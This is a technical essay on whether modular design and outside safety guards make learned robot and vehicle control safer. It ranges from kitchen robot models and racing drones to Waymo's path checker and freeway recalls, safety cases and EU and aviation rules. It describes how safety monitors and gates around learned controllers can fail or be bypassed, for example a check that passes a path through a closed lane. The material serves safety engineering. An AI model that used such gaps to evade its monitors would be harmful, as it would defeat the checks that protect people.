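Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, show that deleting one skill from a model can damage the others. They tried to delete single skills from a model that could perform ten simulated kitchen tasks. For each skill, they worked out how training on that skill alone had changed the parameters, then subtracted a multiple of that change from the full model. This removed five skills while the others partly survived, failed to remove three, and removed two only by destroying all the others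 as well. When the five successful deletions were tested again, the remaining skills kept on average only 52 per cent of their earlier success rate. Deleting three or more skills together left the robot unable to do anything. Other ways of deleting skills may do less damage, but a designer with a list of separate modules can delete one and leave the code of the rest unchanged.

These models also don't reliably stay still when they should. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six of them a blank instruction in a simulated kitchen, with 200 episodes each. All six moved the arm in every episode, and five completed some task in 30.5 to 94 per cent of episodes. The researchers also gave two of the models impossible instructions such as "eat the cream cheese". Those two never held still, and they completed a task nobody had requested in 61 and 73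 per cent of episodes.

The team compared three remedies. One added the sentence "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction. Another trained a model to hold still when it received blank, vague or random text. The third was a gate outside the model, which ran the model twice at the start to get one set of movements for the real instruction and one for a blank. If the two sets were nearly the same, the instruction was making no difference, and the gate held the arm still. In the table, "held still" means that the arm touched nothing, completed nothing and moved less than 5 centimetres.

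| Remedy | Held still when given no real task | Success on real instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None, six models | 0% | 75.5–96% |
| Added sentence, six models | 0% | 1–96% |
| Outside gate, five models | 96–100% | 67.5–97% |
| Outside gate, sixth model (π0.5) | 66–100% | 73.5%, down from 96% |
| Training, first run | 87.5–100% | 95% |
| Training, second run | 1–57% | 91.5% |
| Training, third run | 25–81% | 94% |

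The three training runs differed only in their random seed. None of the trained models completed a task on blank, vague or nonsense instructions, but two often let the arm drift. They had also learned to recognise only non-instructions. When an instruction named an object that wasn't there, all three moved every time and completed some task in 66 to 70 per cent of episodes, about as often as without the training. The outside gate did better overall, but it failed on one model and relies on the model's own outputs, so a team would have to test it again for each model. Jang and colleagues conclude that none of the three remedies stops a robot from acting on an instruction it can't carry out.

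### Training a network to stop midway

A robot may also have to stop a task it has already begun. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an ordinary model start a prohibited task and then handed control to a version trained not to perform it. Several of these versions avoided the task when they controlled the robot from the start but finished it when they took over partway. Others left it unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding.

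The team's own method, called SAFI, starts from recordings of the prohibited task. It replaces every recorded movement with a command to keep the arm where it is and the gripper as it was. The network trains on these altered recordings together with unaltered recordings of the permitted tasks, and training minimises

L = L_hold + L_permitted

Each term is the average difference between the network's commands and those in the recordings. Without the first term, the network kept finishing prohibited tasks, and without the second, it lost its permitted skills.

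On 11 simulated tasks, SAFI cut completion of the prohibited task after a takeover from 99.7 to 1.3 per cent, with no recorded drops or falls. Success on permitted tasks fell by at most 2.3 percentage points in any of the three task groups. But the altered recordings had to cover the middle of the task. When the team used only the part before the gripper closed, the network still avoided the prohibited task when run from the start, but completed it after 98.7 to 100 per cent of takeovers.

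Most of the remaining failures came from one task, placing a bowl on a plate. After a takeover midway, the trained network completed it in 27.5 per cent of episodes, and in 37.5 per cent when episodes ran twice as long. With fixed code that commanded no movement, the completion rate stayed at zero throughout. That comparison favours the fixed code, because the team chose only tasks on which it worked. The experimenters also told the fixed code when to act, whereas the trained network had to recognise the prohibited task from the images and the instruction.

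I would therefore use training to make a network less likely to start or continue a prohibited task, and code outside the network to ensure that it stops. SAFI's results come from one type of model and one training seed, and the results of similar training by Jang and colleagues varied widely from seed to seed.

SAFI also suits only tasks in which holding still is safe, so the bridge drone would still need its conventional retreat module.

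### Whether the guard must be outside the model

In the position paper *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that training alone can never ensure the safety of a robot controlled by a foundation model. A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data, such as a language model or a vision-language-action model. However well it is trained, it will meet situations that its training didn't cover, and if its commands go straight to the motors, nothing stops a bad one. Kim, Chen and colleagues therefore call for a guard that the model can't bypass and that shares no parameters or training goals with it.

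Kim and colleagues also want the guard itself to have separate parts. A decision gate rejects unsuitable plans, and an action gate works as an action filter. The action gate can prevent collisions, which the decision gate reacts too slowly to do, but it can't detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous, which the decision gate might.

The two gates have to work together. In the paper's example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards it. A decision gate with a fixed rule about hot objects and children would reject the plan, leaving the robot standing there with the pan. The paper instead proposes that the decision gate let the robot continue as long as the action gate can keep it a metre from the child, rather than the usual 0.3 metres. The paper reports no experiments, but the eight blocked faults in the robot-crew study are evidence for its central point, at least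 for faults that a designer can list.

The best reply comes from experiments in which an outside guard made each movement safer but kept the robot from doing its job. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot reaching for an onion among hazardous bottles. The network kept moving the gripper towards the onion and the guard kept turning it away, without resolution. A likely reason, given in *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), is that corrections move the robot into states missing from the network's training data, where its next commands are unreliable. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), the most cautious way of choosing movements halved a measure of safety violations over 172 simulated tasks, but completion fell from 58.1 to 40.7 per cent. Even the share of tasks completed without any violation fell, from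 30.8 to 25.6 per cent.

As with the warehouse robot, these results are evidence against adding a guard to a finished network more than against using a guard at all. *Intervention-Robust VLA* keeps its filter and trains the network on more varied demonstrations so that the network can cope with the filter's corrections. The onion robot completed its task after its network had trained on the guard's corrections. Kim and colleagues also want models to learn not to propose what the gates will reject. But retraining may not always be necessary, since *VLPSA* (2026) adds a whole-body collision filter to an unchanged model and gives conditions under which the filter guarantees that the robot avoids collisions.

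A harder problem for the position paper is whether a decision gate can be independent. To recognise the painter's rope, or a child near a hot pan, the gate probably needs a large model of its own. Kim and colleagues concede that models from different makers can share training data and design choices, so they may fail in the same situations. A gate and a planner can also fail together if they share a camera. *EMBGuard* (2026), which trains a separate model to spot hazards in a robot's plans, acknowledges that this model can miss a lit stove outside the camera's view, and a planner using that camera would miss it too. Such gates must also catch deliberate misuse, because current vision-language-action models can't refuse a request. But Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, found that text-screening models mostly catch harmful intent only when the request states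 it bluntly.

The case for an outside action gate is therefore much stronger than the case for any current decision gate. An engineer can build the action gate from conventional code and calculate what it will do. A decision gate based on a large model needs testing like any other learned part, preferably on the same hazards as the planner it guards. The decision gate may also take seconds to respond. Kim and colleagues suggest making the action gate more cautious during that delay, which for the bridge drone could mean hovering well clear of the pier until the decision gate approves the next skill.

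## Whether splitting the task has made learned control safer

A fair test would compare a split controller with an unsplit one and keep everything else the same, including the amount of training and the guard. Testers would also count harm, such as collisions, separately from success, because a robot can reach its goal after hitting furniture along the way, or avoid collisions by never moving.

For the bridge drone, a full test needs four versions. A network flies either the whole inspection or only the stretch beside the pier, with the monitor either on or off. Comparing the two versions without the monitor shows the effect of splitting alone. Adding the monitor to each shows the monitor's effect, and whether it is greater for the split drone, as supporters of splitting would expect. If one version crashes once in 100 flights and another once in 200, a team needs about 4,700 flights of each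 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

None of the main comparisons meets all three conditions. Lee and colleagues assembled furniture with a simulated arm, and Qin and colleagues switched between networks at set times. Both studies gave the two sides of the comparison equal training, but they measured how much of the job the robot finished, not how much damage it did. Neary and colleagues called their own labyrinth comparison unfair, and Desai and colleagues gave no crash count for a drone without a safeguard.

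### The case for a single network

Modules pass each other information that an engineer has chosen in advance. In drone racing, a planner usually gives the controller a trajectory, a list of the positions the drone should reach and when. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero et al., 2023) argues that this interface leaves out things the controller needs. For example, a trajectory doesn't show that half a metre of error is harmless in open air but causes a crash at the edge of a gate. A drone that falls behind schedule may cut a corner and crash because its controller is aiming for a position the drone can no longer reach in time.

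Errors can also grow as they pass from module to module. A home robot may map an open doorway as a wall because its depth camera gives noisy readings when it views the door at an angle. The planner then works correctly, but from a wrong map, so the robot never enters the room. If engineers train the whole system together, the later modules can learn to account for the mistakes the earlier ones tend to make.

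The third argument concerns what each part is trained to do. Engineers usually tune a module to a target of its own, such as staying close to a path, and a better score on that target doesn't guarantee a better flight. Song and colleagues trained a network on the race itself. At each time step k, it earned

rₖ = ‖gₖ − pₖ₋₁‖ − ‖gₖ − pₖ‖ − 0.01‖ωₖ‖

where p is the drone's position, g the centre of the next gate and ω the drone's rate of rotation. In words, the network earned one point for each metre gained towards the gate, less a small charge for spinning. A crash cost 10 points and finishing the race earned 10. No planner told the drone which line to fly.

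Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, adds a practical objection to splitting the task in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Early self-driving software had separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and notice when a light turned green. Waymo calls this "modular spaghetti" and says nobody can maintain it at scale.

If these arguments are right, splitting a task can make a robot more dangerous, because a warning can get lost at any boundary between modules.

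### Drone racing

Song and colleagues tested this on a real racing drone. They compared their network with two conventional methods that split the job into planning and control. One tracked a precomputed trajectory with a set time for every position, and the other followed a planned path but chose its own timing. All three controllers were based on the same simple model of the drone. Before flying the real drone, the team tested each controller from 50 starting positions on that model, with thrust and drag varied at random, and on a more realistic one. The table shows how often each method completed the course.

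| Method | Simple model | Realistic model | Real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track a planned trajectory | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Follow a planned path, timing free | 76% | 20% | 50% |
| Network trained on progress through the gates | 100% | 100% | 85% |

The network might have won because it learned or because it had no trajectory to follow, so the team tested these explanations separately. They first trained a network to track the same trajectory as the conventional controller. It tracked less accurately than that controller, and both failed on the realistic model, so learning alone did not help. The team then used one learning algorithm to train two networks, rewarding one for tracking the trajectory and the other for progress through the gates. Both flew well on the simple model, but only the network rewarded for progress passed every gate on the realistic one. It flew closer to the middle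 of each gate, which left more room for error.

This is unusually direct evidence about the effect of splitting the task, because the algorithm and the drone stayed the same while the interface changed. Here, the split itself made the results worse. But the planner had produced the fastest possible trajectory, which uses all the available thrust and leaves none for correcting errors. The path-following method, which had a looser interface, did better on every test. Song and colleagues also cite earlier work in which engineers planned the trajectory with less thrust than the motors could deliver. The tracking method then completed every flight, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds, compared with 5.35 for the network. On that evidence, the split made the drone slower, but made it less safe only when the planned trajectory left no spare thrust.

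An inspection drone does not need to fly fast, so this result is a weak argument against splitting its task. Strong gusts could still use up its spare thrust, and a rigid trajectory beside the pier would then carry the same risk.

The network in these tests wasn't fully end-to-end either. Motion-capture cameras measured the drone's position almost perfectly, so the network never had to estimate it from onboard sensors. Also using motion capture, the network beat three professional human pilots, two of them international champions. On a more powerful drone that reached 108 kilometres an hour, it completed all 15 laps. Those laps came from only five flights, so the true failure rate per flight could still be as high as 45 per cent.

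Later systems have not needed the cameras. *Race to Recovery* (2026) reviews work on racing and drifting and concludes that reinforcement learning is now the strongest approach when a vehicle is at the limit of its grip or thrust. In 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a race in Abu Dhabi, a first for an international competition according to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025). The drone's network sent commands directly to the motors, according to *AI drone beats human champions for the first time* (Tom's Hardware).

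In the next final, in January 2026, the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat a drone from the team TII Racing in a best-of-nine series after the drone made a mistake (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). TII Racing had set the event's fastest autonomous lap, at 12.03 seconds (DroneLife, 2026, *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance*).

These races show that a network can control a drone's motors at very high speed. They provide little evidence about safety, because racing rewards risk and a team that crashes loses only a heat and some parts. They also compare one team's whole system with another's, or with a person, so the results can't show what dividing the software contributed.

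### Finding objects in real homes

The best-known result in favour of splitting comes from *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022), in which Gervet, Chintala and colleagues sent a wheeled robot into six homes it had never seen. In each of 60 episodes, the robot had 200 steps to find an object, such as a chair or a toilet, and stop within a metre of it. An episode also counted as a failure after more than 20 collisions.

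The team compared three designs:

- The modular design used one network to recognise objects and put them on a map, and another to choose where on the map to look next. Conventional code planned the route and moved the robot.
- The classical design was the same, except that a fixed rule sent the robot to the nearest unexplored area.
- The end-to-end design used networks throughout. A main network took the camera images, together with the output of a separately trained object detector, and chose every movement.

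Gervet and colleagues published the number of collisions in every episode, which lets readers consider harm separately from success. The last two columns of the table are averages over those records.

| Design | Success in simulation | Success in homes | Collisions per episode | Collisions per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Classical | 78% | 80% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
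| End-to-end | 48% | 23% | 14.6 | 10.9 |

The end-to-end robot collided about twice as often per step as the other two designs. It exceeded the 20-collision limit in 18 episodes, compared with two episodes for each of the others. All three used the same laser scanner to detect collisions, so better detection doesn't explain the difference.

The paper's summary reports a steeper fall for the end-to-end design, from 77 per cent in simulation to 23 per cent in homes, but those figures come from different networks. The team built four end-to-end versions and tried each ten times in one home. The version that scored 77 per cent in simulation failed all ten attempts. The version that went on to the full test had scored only 48 per cent in simulation but succeeded in three of its ten attempts.

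The modular design's small lead over the classical one may be due to chance. There were eight episodes in which only the modular robot succeeded and two in which only the classical robot did. If the designs were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against that end-to-end network, but weak evidence for using a network to choose where to look.

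Gervet and colleagues attribute the gap to the map. They had trained the networks in simulated homes, whose images looked quite unlike real ones. An object detector trained on simulated images had an accuracy score of 0.45 on such images but only 0.10 on real ones. A map of walls and furniture looks much the same in simulated and real homes, so the network that chose where to look still received familiar inputs in a real home. The end-to-end network received the images directly, so its inputs were unfamiliar at every step.

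On this account, the higher success rate came from the interface, which kept misleading detail away from the network. The lower collision rate probably came from the conventional code that moved the robot, because the rate hardly changed when a fixed rule replaced the network above that code. The team didn't test an end-to-end network that received simplified images, so it is unknown how much of the gap one would have closed. The two designs were also trained differently. The end-to-end network learned from 80,000 human demonstrations, while the modular design's search network learned by trial and error and had much less to learn.

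The modular robot also collided at least once in 54 of its 60 episodes, despite its 90 per cent success rate. That may be tolerable for a slow robot in a living room, but even one collision is unacceptable for a drone beside a concrete pier.

The result agreed with an earlier thesis, *Building Intelligent Autonomous Navigation Agents* (2021), which found that modular learning consistently beat both classical and end-to-end methods on navigation tasks and carried over well to a real robot. Both works predate today's large models trained on vast numbers of real images. Such a model might have much less trouble with an unfamiliar home, so the 23 per cent figure is a poor guide to what end-to-end policies can do today.

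### When an interface helps

The racing and home experiments used interfaces that left out different kinds of information, which is why their results seem to contradict each other. The racing trajectory didn't show where an error would be dangerous, which the controller needed, while the map left out details that would have caused the network to make mistakes. A designer therefore has to ask what a proposed interface would remove. For the gust module, an input that gives only the distance to the pier would leave out the ledges and cables around it, while raw camera images could cause errors in a network trained in a simulator. A set of distances in several directions might avoid both problems.

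Both experiments divided the task by function, one into planning and control and the other into seeing, choosing and moving, rather than into stages such as take-off, transit and inspection. The evidence on stages comes mainly from simulated robot arms and mazes. Those experiments measured how much the robots completed and how quickly they learned, so they don't show that dividing a flight into stages prevents crashes.

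Makers of humanoid robots have been replacing hand-written control code with neural networks. Figure, an American company, announced in January 2026 that a single network had replaced more than 100,000 lines of code for balance and movement. The robot kept its layered design, in which slower networks above this one interpret the scene and choose actions. To show that the change made the robot safer, Figure would need to compare falls and collisions per hour before and after.

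### Learned pilots behind safety limits

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out new control software. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, have had learned controllers fly it in mock dogfights. The Air Current, an aviation publication, reports that the AI had control only under tightly constrained conditions. A system of "safety trips" monitors more than 200 limits to keep the jet within a safe range. Engineers proved that system in the late 1990s, and the school left it unchanged when it upgraded the jet for machine learning in 2022.

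The jet also carried safety pilots, who could disengage the AI independently. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the school is based, they never had to during the dogfights. This is a good record, but it doesn't show how many accidents the pilots' switch would have prevented. A count of how often the automatic trips ended a test would be better evidence about the guard.

The guard clearly made the flights possible. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* attributes the long prohibition of machine learning in such aircraft to high risk and the lack of independent control. The safety pilots and the trips supplied that control, and engineers didn't have to verify the network first.

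Another improvement came from training. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, the company's account of its own work on the jet, describes early flights in which the AI closed in too aggressively on its opponent before a gunshot. The pilots suggested a rule that tied closing speed to the distance between the aircraft, and engineers built it into training. The company reports that precision and safety improved at once. A limit learned in training can still fail in an unfamiliar situation, so the trips remained necessary.

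The flights also showed why a guard should watch for unfamiliar conditions. A programme official told Space War that the first ones had no major issues but differed in some ways from the simulations. In 2025, students at the school worked with Lockheed Martin on the Have Remy project. According to Aerospace America, they trained networks to dodge missiles in simplified, randomised simulations, then flew them on the X-62A. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) adds that the students gave feedback on software that monitors how closely a network's behaviour in flight matches its simulated behaviour. Such a monitor could act as a confidence trigger, because a growing mismatch suggests that the simulated tests no longer apply.

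Ordinary F-16s offer clearer evidence that guards improve safety. Since 2014, the US Air Force has equipped many of them with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which compares the jet's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't react, perhaps after passing out in a hard turn, the system rolls the jet upright, pulls it up and then hands back control. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

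This system is a monitor with a fallback controller, much like the Simplex architecture, except that it guards a person. Nobody split the pilot's task, so the benefit came entirely from the guard. The designers ranked not impeding the pilot above avoiding collisions, so the system waits until almost the last moment to intervene. Qin and colleagues' robot-arm filter reflects the opposite priority, since it prevented violations by blocking nearly every command. However, the ground is a much easier hazard to guard against than another aircraft or a painter's rope under a bridge, because it stays still and engineers can map it in advance.

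### How Waymo divides and checks its driver

Driverless cars have a far longer record than any of these aircraft. Waymo's software is neither a set of separate modules nor a single unchecked network. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model with three main parts:

- A fast encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers.
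- A slower vision-language model interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead.
- A decoder takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car.

The parts of Waymo's model exchange learned signals that an engineer can't read directly, and Waymo can train all the parts together, using errors in the car's final path to adjust each one. This provides much of the benefit claimed for end-to-end training. The model also produces a readable list of objects, road features and their properties, which other software can check. The model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate it.

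In Waymo's cars, a separate onboard layer checks every path before the car follows it. Waymo says this layer tests paths against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The company considers the layer essential because engineers can't easily see how a pure end-to-end network reaches its decisions. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, also notes in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate.

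Waymo has thus moved towards fewer, larger models while keeping a guard outside them. Its networks drive the whole trip rather than being confined to one stage, as the gust module is. Waymo says the guard is AI-based and draws on reinforcement learning, which makes it different from a Simplex monitor and means it needs testing like any other learned part.

The guard may not be fully independent of the system it checks. According to the 2025 description, the decoder that proposes the car's paths also produces signals for checking them. If the encoder misses a row of cones, the proposed path and the check could both be wrong.

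### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They were in 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death. The human figures are adjusted for where in each city Waymo's cars drive. The human figure for all injury crashes also allows for the estimated 32 per cent that nobody reports to the police.

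An outside study also found a large reduction. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, counted only crashes serious enough that a driver would normally report them to the police. It found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports this as 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers.

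This is good evidence that the whole system is safer than the average human driver on city streets, but it can't show that splitting the software made it safer. That would require a comparison with an unsplit neural network, and Waymo's cars differ from human drivers in many other ways. They have lidar and detailed maps, they don't drink or get tired, and remote staff can help them. The guard's share of the benefit is also unknown, because the comparison covers the whole system. Comparing Waymo with a company that uses a single end-to-end network would be a fairer test, but the two would probably also differ in their sensors, maps and cities.

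### Construction zones on freeways

The human benchmark excludes freeways, where Waymo had its most serious trouble in 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, says that on six occasions in April its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents and recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles.

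According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo changed the software to improve recognition, give construction zones more weight and slow the car when it might be in one. The company began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, citing repeated incursions that earlier corrections hadn't stopped. Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries. It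 then paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them, which Aguilar Prieto (2026) lists in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Further recalls followed later that month, according to Chen (2026) in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

These failures don't show that splitting is dangerous, or that a more divided system would have avoided them. Whether a fixed order of priority, as in a behaviour tree, would have helped depends on the cause. If the car recognised the cones but gave them too little weight, a fixed order could have kept it out of the closed lane, but the same order could also have forced it towards whatever hazard it was trying to avoid. If the car didn't recognise the closure, no order of priority would have helped, because the condition for responding would never have been met.

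They do show a limit of the checking layer, which was meant to reject paths that risked a collision or broke a traffic law. The cars still entered the closed lanes. A path between two cones may touch nothing and require no hard braking, so a check based on physics alone would pass it. To reject the path, the layer also needs information that the lane is closed, which may come from the same perception system that failed to detect the closure.

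Waymo finally succeeded with a simpler restriction, which was to stop its driverless freeway trips. It continued its service on city streets and kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. This restriction is a sandbox in the form of an entry condition, but it did not require dividing the software into modules. A company could restrict a single end-to-end network in the same way.

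Waymo could produce much better evidence about its checking layer than the crash record provides. Its simulator covers tens of billions of miles, so the company could run the same traffic with the layer on and off and compare the number of collisions. It could also publish how often the layer rejects a path on real roads and how many of those paths would have ended in a crash. The effect of splitting the task would be harder to measure, because Waymo would also have to train an unsplit version of its driver on the same data and run it behind the same checks.

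## Judging a finished design against safety standards and law

An assessor of the finished bridge drone must decide whether its makers have shown that it is safe enough to fly. The makers usually present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. It starts with one claim about the whole system, divides that into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for writing such arguments about machine learning, to networks that learn by trial and error. Its worked example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding with anything.

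For each claim, the assessor should also ask what finding would prove it wrong. Safety engineers call such a finding a defeater, and looking for one is often quicker than adding up favourable results. For example, if one line of code lets the network's commands bypass the speed cap, a thousand good flights that never ran that line are very little evidence that the cap works.

### A short case for the gust module

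Suppose the makers claim that the network can fly the drone beside a pier, in winds up to 8 metres per second, without hitting the concrete. This claim depends on four smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The network cannot start outside its conditions | A review of the code that starts it, and one test per condition in which only that condition is false | A second way to start it, such as a pilot's switch that skips the checks, or a wind estimate that reads too low |
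| 2. Its commands cannot exceed their limits | Tests with oversized, missing and non-numeric commands, and a search for other paths to the motors | A leftover test mode that sends the network's output straight to the motors |
| 3. The monitor stops it in time | Measured reaction times, braking tests in wind and the rangefinder's largest error | One logged delay longer than the calculation allows |
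| 4. The retreat module can take over wherever the network stops | A proof, or simulations that start from the full range of speeds, tilts and winds | A flight log in which the network stopped at a steeper tilt or in a stronger wind than any test covered |

The assessor can check the third claim with a short calculation. Suppose the drone is flying towards the pier at its capped speed of 0.5 metres per second when it crosses the 0.7-metre trigger. The monitor and the retreat module need up to 0.3 seconds to react. A gust is pushing the drone towards the pier at 1 metre per second squared, and the drone can brake at only 3 metres per second squared against it. The drone travels about 0.2 metres before it starts to brake and another 0.11 while braking. Adding 0.1 metres for rangefinder error brings the total to about 0.4 metres, which leaves 0.3 to spare. But if the computer stalls for a quarter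 of a second at the moment the drone crosses the trigger, the total rises to 0.71 metres and the drone could hit the pier, so a single stall of that length in the flight logs would be enough to refute the claim.

The calculation also depends on the second claim, because without the speed cap the monitor would have to act at 1.04 metres in the same gust. A finding against the cap would therefore invalidate both claims.

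Testing the retreat module only in winds up to 8 metres per second, the limit above which the network stops, would be too narrow a test of the fourth claim. A gust can take the wind from 7 to 14 metres per second within a second or two, and the module would then start in a wind it had never been tested in.

Even if all four claims hold, the drone could hit a painter's rope or land in the river, because none of the claims covers those hazards. The assessor needs the makers' full list of hazards, with a claim for each. The case should also show that the drone can do its job, since a filter can prevent nearly all violations while keeping a robot almost motionless, as happened with Qin and colleagues' robot arm. If the evidence consists of trials, there must be enough of them to support the failure rate the makers claim.

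A safety case applies to one version of the network. After retraining, the makers have to check the fourth claim again, but the first three still hold if nobody has changed the code around the network.

### Which rules apply to the drone

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces the current machinery directive on 20 January 2027. It excludes means of transport by air, as well as aviation products where EU aviation law already covers the same safety requirements. The bridge drone is therefore probably excluded, but its makers should confirm this with the authorities, because a drone that carries only a camera may not count as a means of transport. The regulation does cover machinery mounted on an aircraft, so an arm that taps the concrete for hollow spots would have to comply. Most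 of the ground robots and robot arms described earlier would also have to comply once a company sold them for ordinary work.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July and in force since 27 July, removed machinery from the part of the AI Act whose requirements for high-risk systems apply directly to products. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, this means a manufacturer should not need separate assessments for the AI component and the whole machine.

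Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI increasingly does the work of mechanical safeguards, and that a failure can kill. The objection's strength depends on what the Commission writes. The date alone is not evidence of weaker protection, because the same law set 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products that remain directly under the AI Act.

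The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates aviation, has only draft rules on machine learning. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, these cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leave reinforcement learning for later. If the gust module learned by trial and error and flies without a pilot's close supervision, both limits exclude it. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the third issue of its concept paper on AI, which covers reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a person may be far away or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. A concept paper isn't law, but it is the best available indication of what EASA will ask for.

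Two further documents are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires them. The standards body ASTM wrote F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), with drones in mind. It describes how to put a guard around an aircraft function that nobody can certify in the usual way. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI in safety functions across industry. Because it is a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, TS 22440, which is meant to contain requirements, so an assessor should look for the latest edition before relying on the 2024 report.

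### Where an outside guard earns credit

F3269 gives a guard the most credit. It calls the network a "complex function", meaning anything that engineers didn't develop under accepted aviation methods. A human pilot can fill the same role, as in the standard's first example, a ground-collision system like the one on F-16s. Engineers have to build four parts around the complex function to the level of rigour that a safety assessment sets:

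- an input manager, which checks sensor data before the other parts use it;
- a monitor;
- a switch, which sends the motors commands from exactly one source at a time;
- one or more recovery functions, the standard's name for fallback controllers.

The network doesn't have to meet that level. ASTM offers this method as an alternative to design-time assurance, the usual practice of showing before flight that each component is sound. It also intends the method to let a team improve the network after certification without repeating much of the work, which would help a team that retrains on each season's winds a great deal.

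In return, the designer has to calculate where the guard works. For each recovery function, the designer finds the set of operating points from which it can keep the aircraft safe, and for each monitor, the set in which it can detect misbehaviour. With R for the first kind of set and M for the second, the coverage is

D = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

and the aircraft may use the system only inside D. If the retreat module works in winds up to 12 metres per second and the rangefinder is reliable only in dry air, the drone may fly beside the pier only in dry weather, and only where a gust above 12 is not expected.

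The formula pools all of a drone's monitors, so it can hide a hazard that none of them reliably covers. Because a battery monitor works everywhere, the formula could count rain as a monitored condition even though nothing reliably measures the distance to the pier in rain. An assessor should ask for a separate calculation for each hazard.

The standard also requires the designer to measure every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, which supports the safety case's third claim, and to prevent harmful jolts when control switches, which supports the fourth. Where monitors can disagree, an arbitrator has to choose between them. On the bridge drone, for example, the wind trigger might call for a retreat just as a motor fault calls for an immediate descent. Recovery functions may use only data that the input manager has checked, so a camera-based distance estimate from a second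 network could not go straight to the retreat module.

The Machinery Regulation gives less direct credit for a guard. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy, the control system must not cause actions "beyond its defined task and movement space". The requirement applies to the whole control system, so a manufacturer could meet it with conventional code that limits where the machine goes and what it does, whatever the network has learned. CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary from the farm-machinery industry, mentions physical borders and obstacle detection as two ways to keep a mobile robot in its working area.

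The task limit in that phrase is harder to enforce than the space limit. Jang and colleagues tested kitchen models that completed tasks nobody had requested. If those tasks were on the machine's approved list, the robot would still be within its defined task. Another provision may cover this case, because it requires manufacturers to pay particular attention to preventing unexpected starts.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to first remove hazards or reduce them through the design itself, then add protective devices, and only then warn users about the remaining risk. They should therefore make a drone lighter and shield its propellers before adding a monitor. Having the network output velocities instead of motor forces arguably also comes before a monitor, because it gives the network fewer ways to cause harm.

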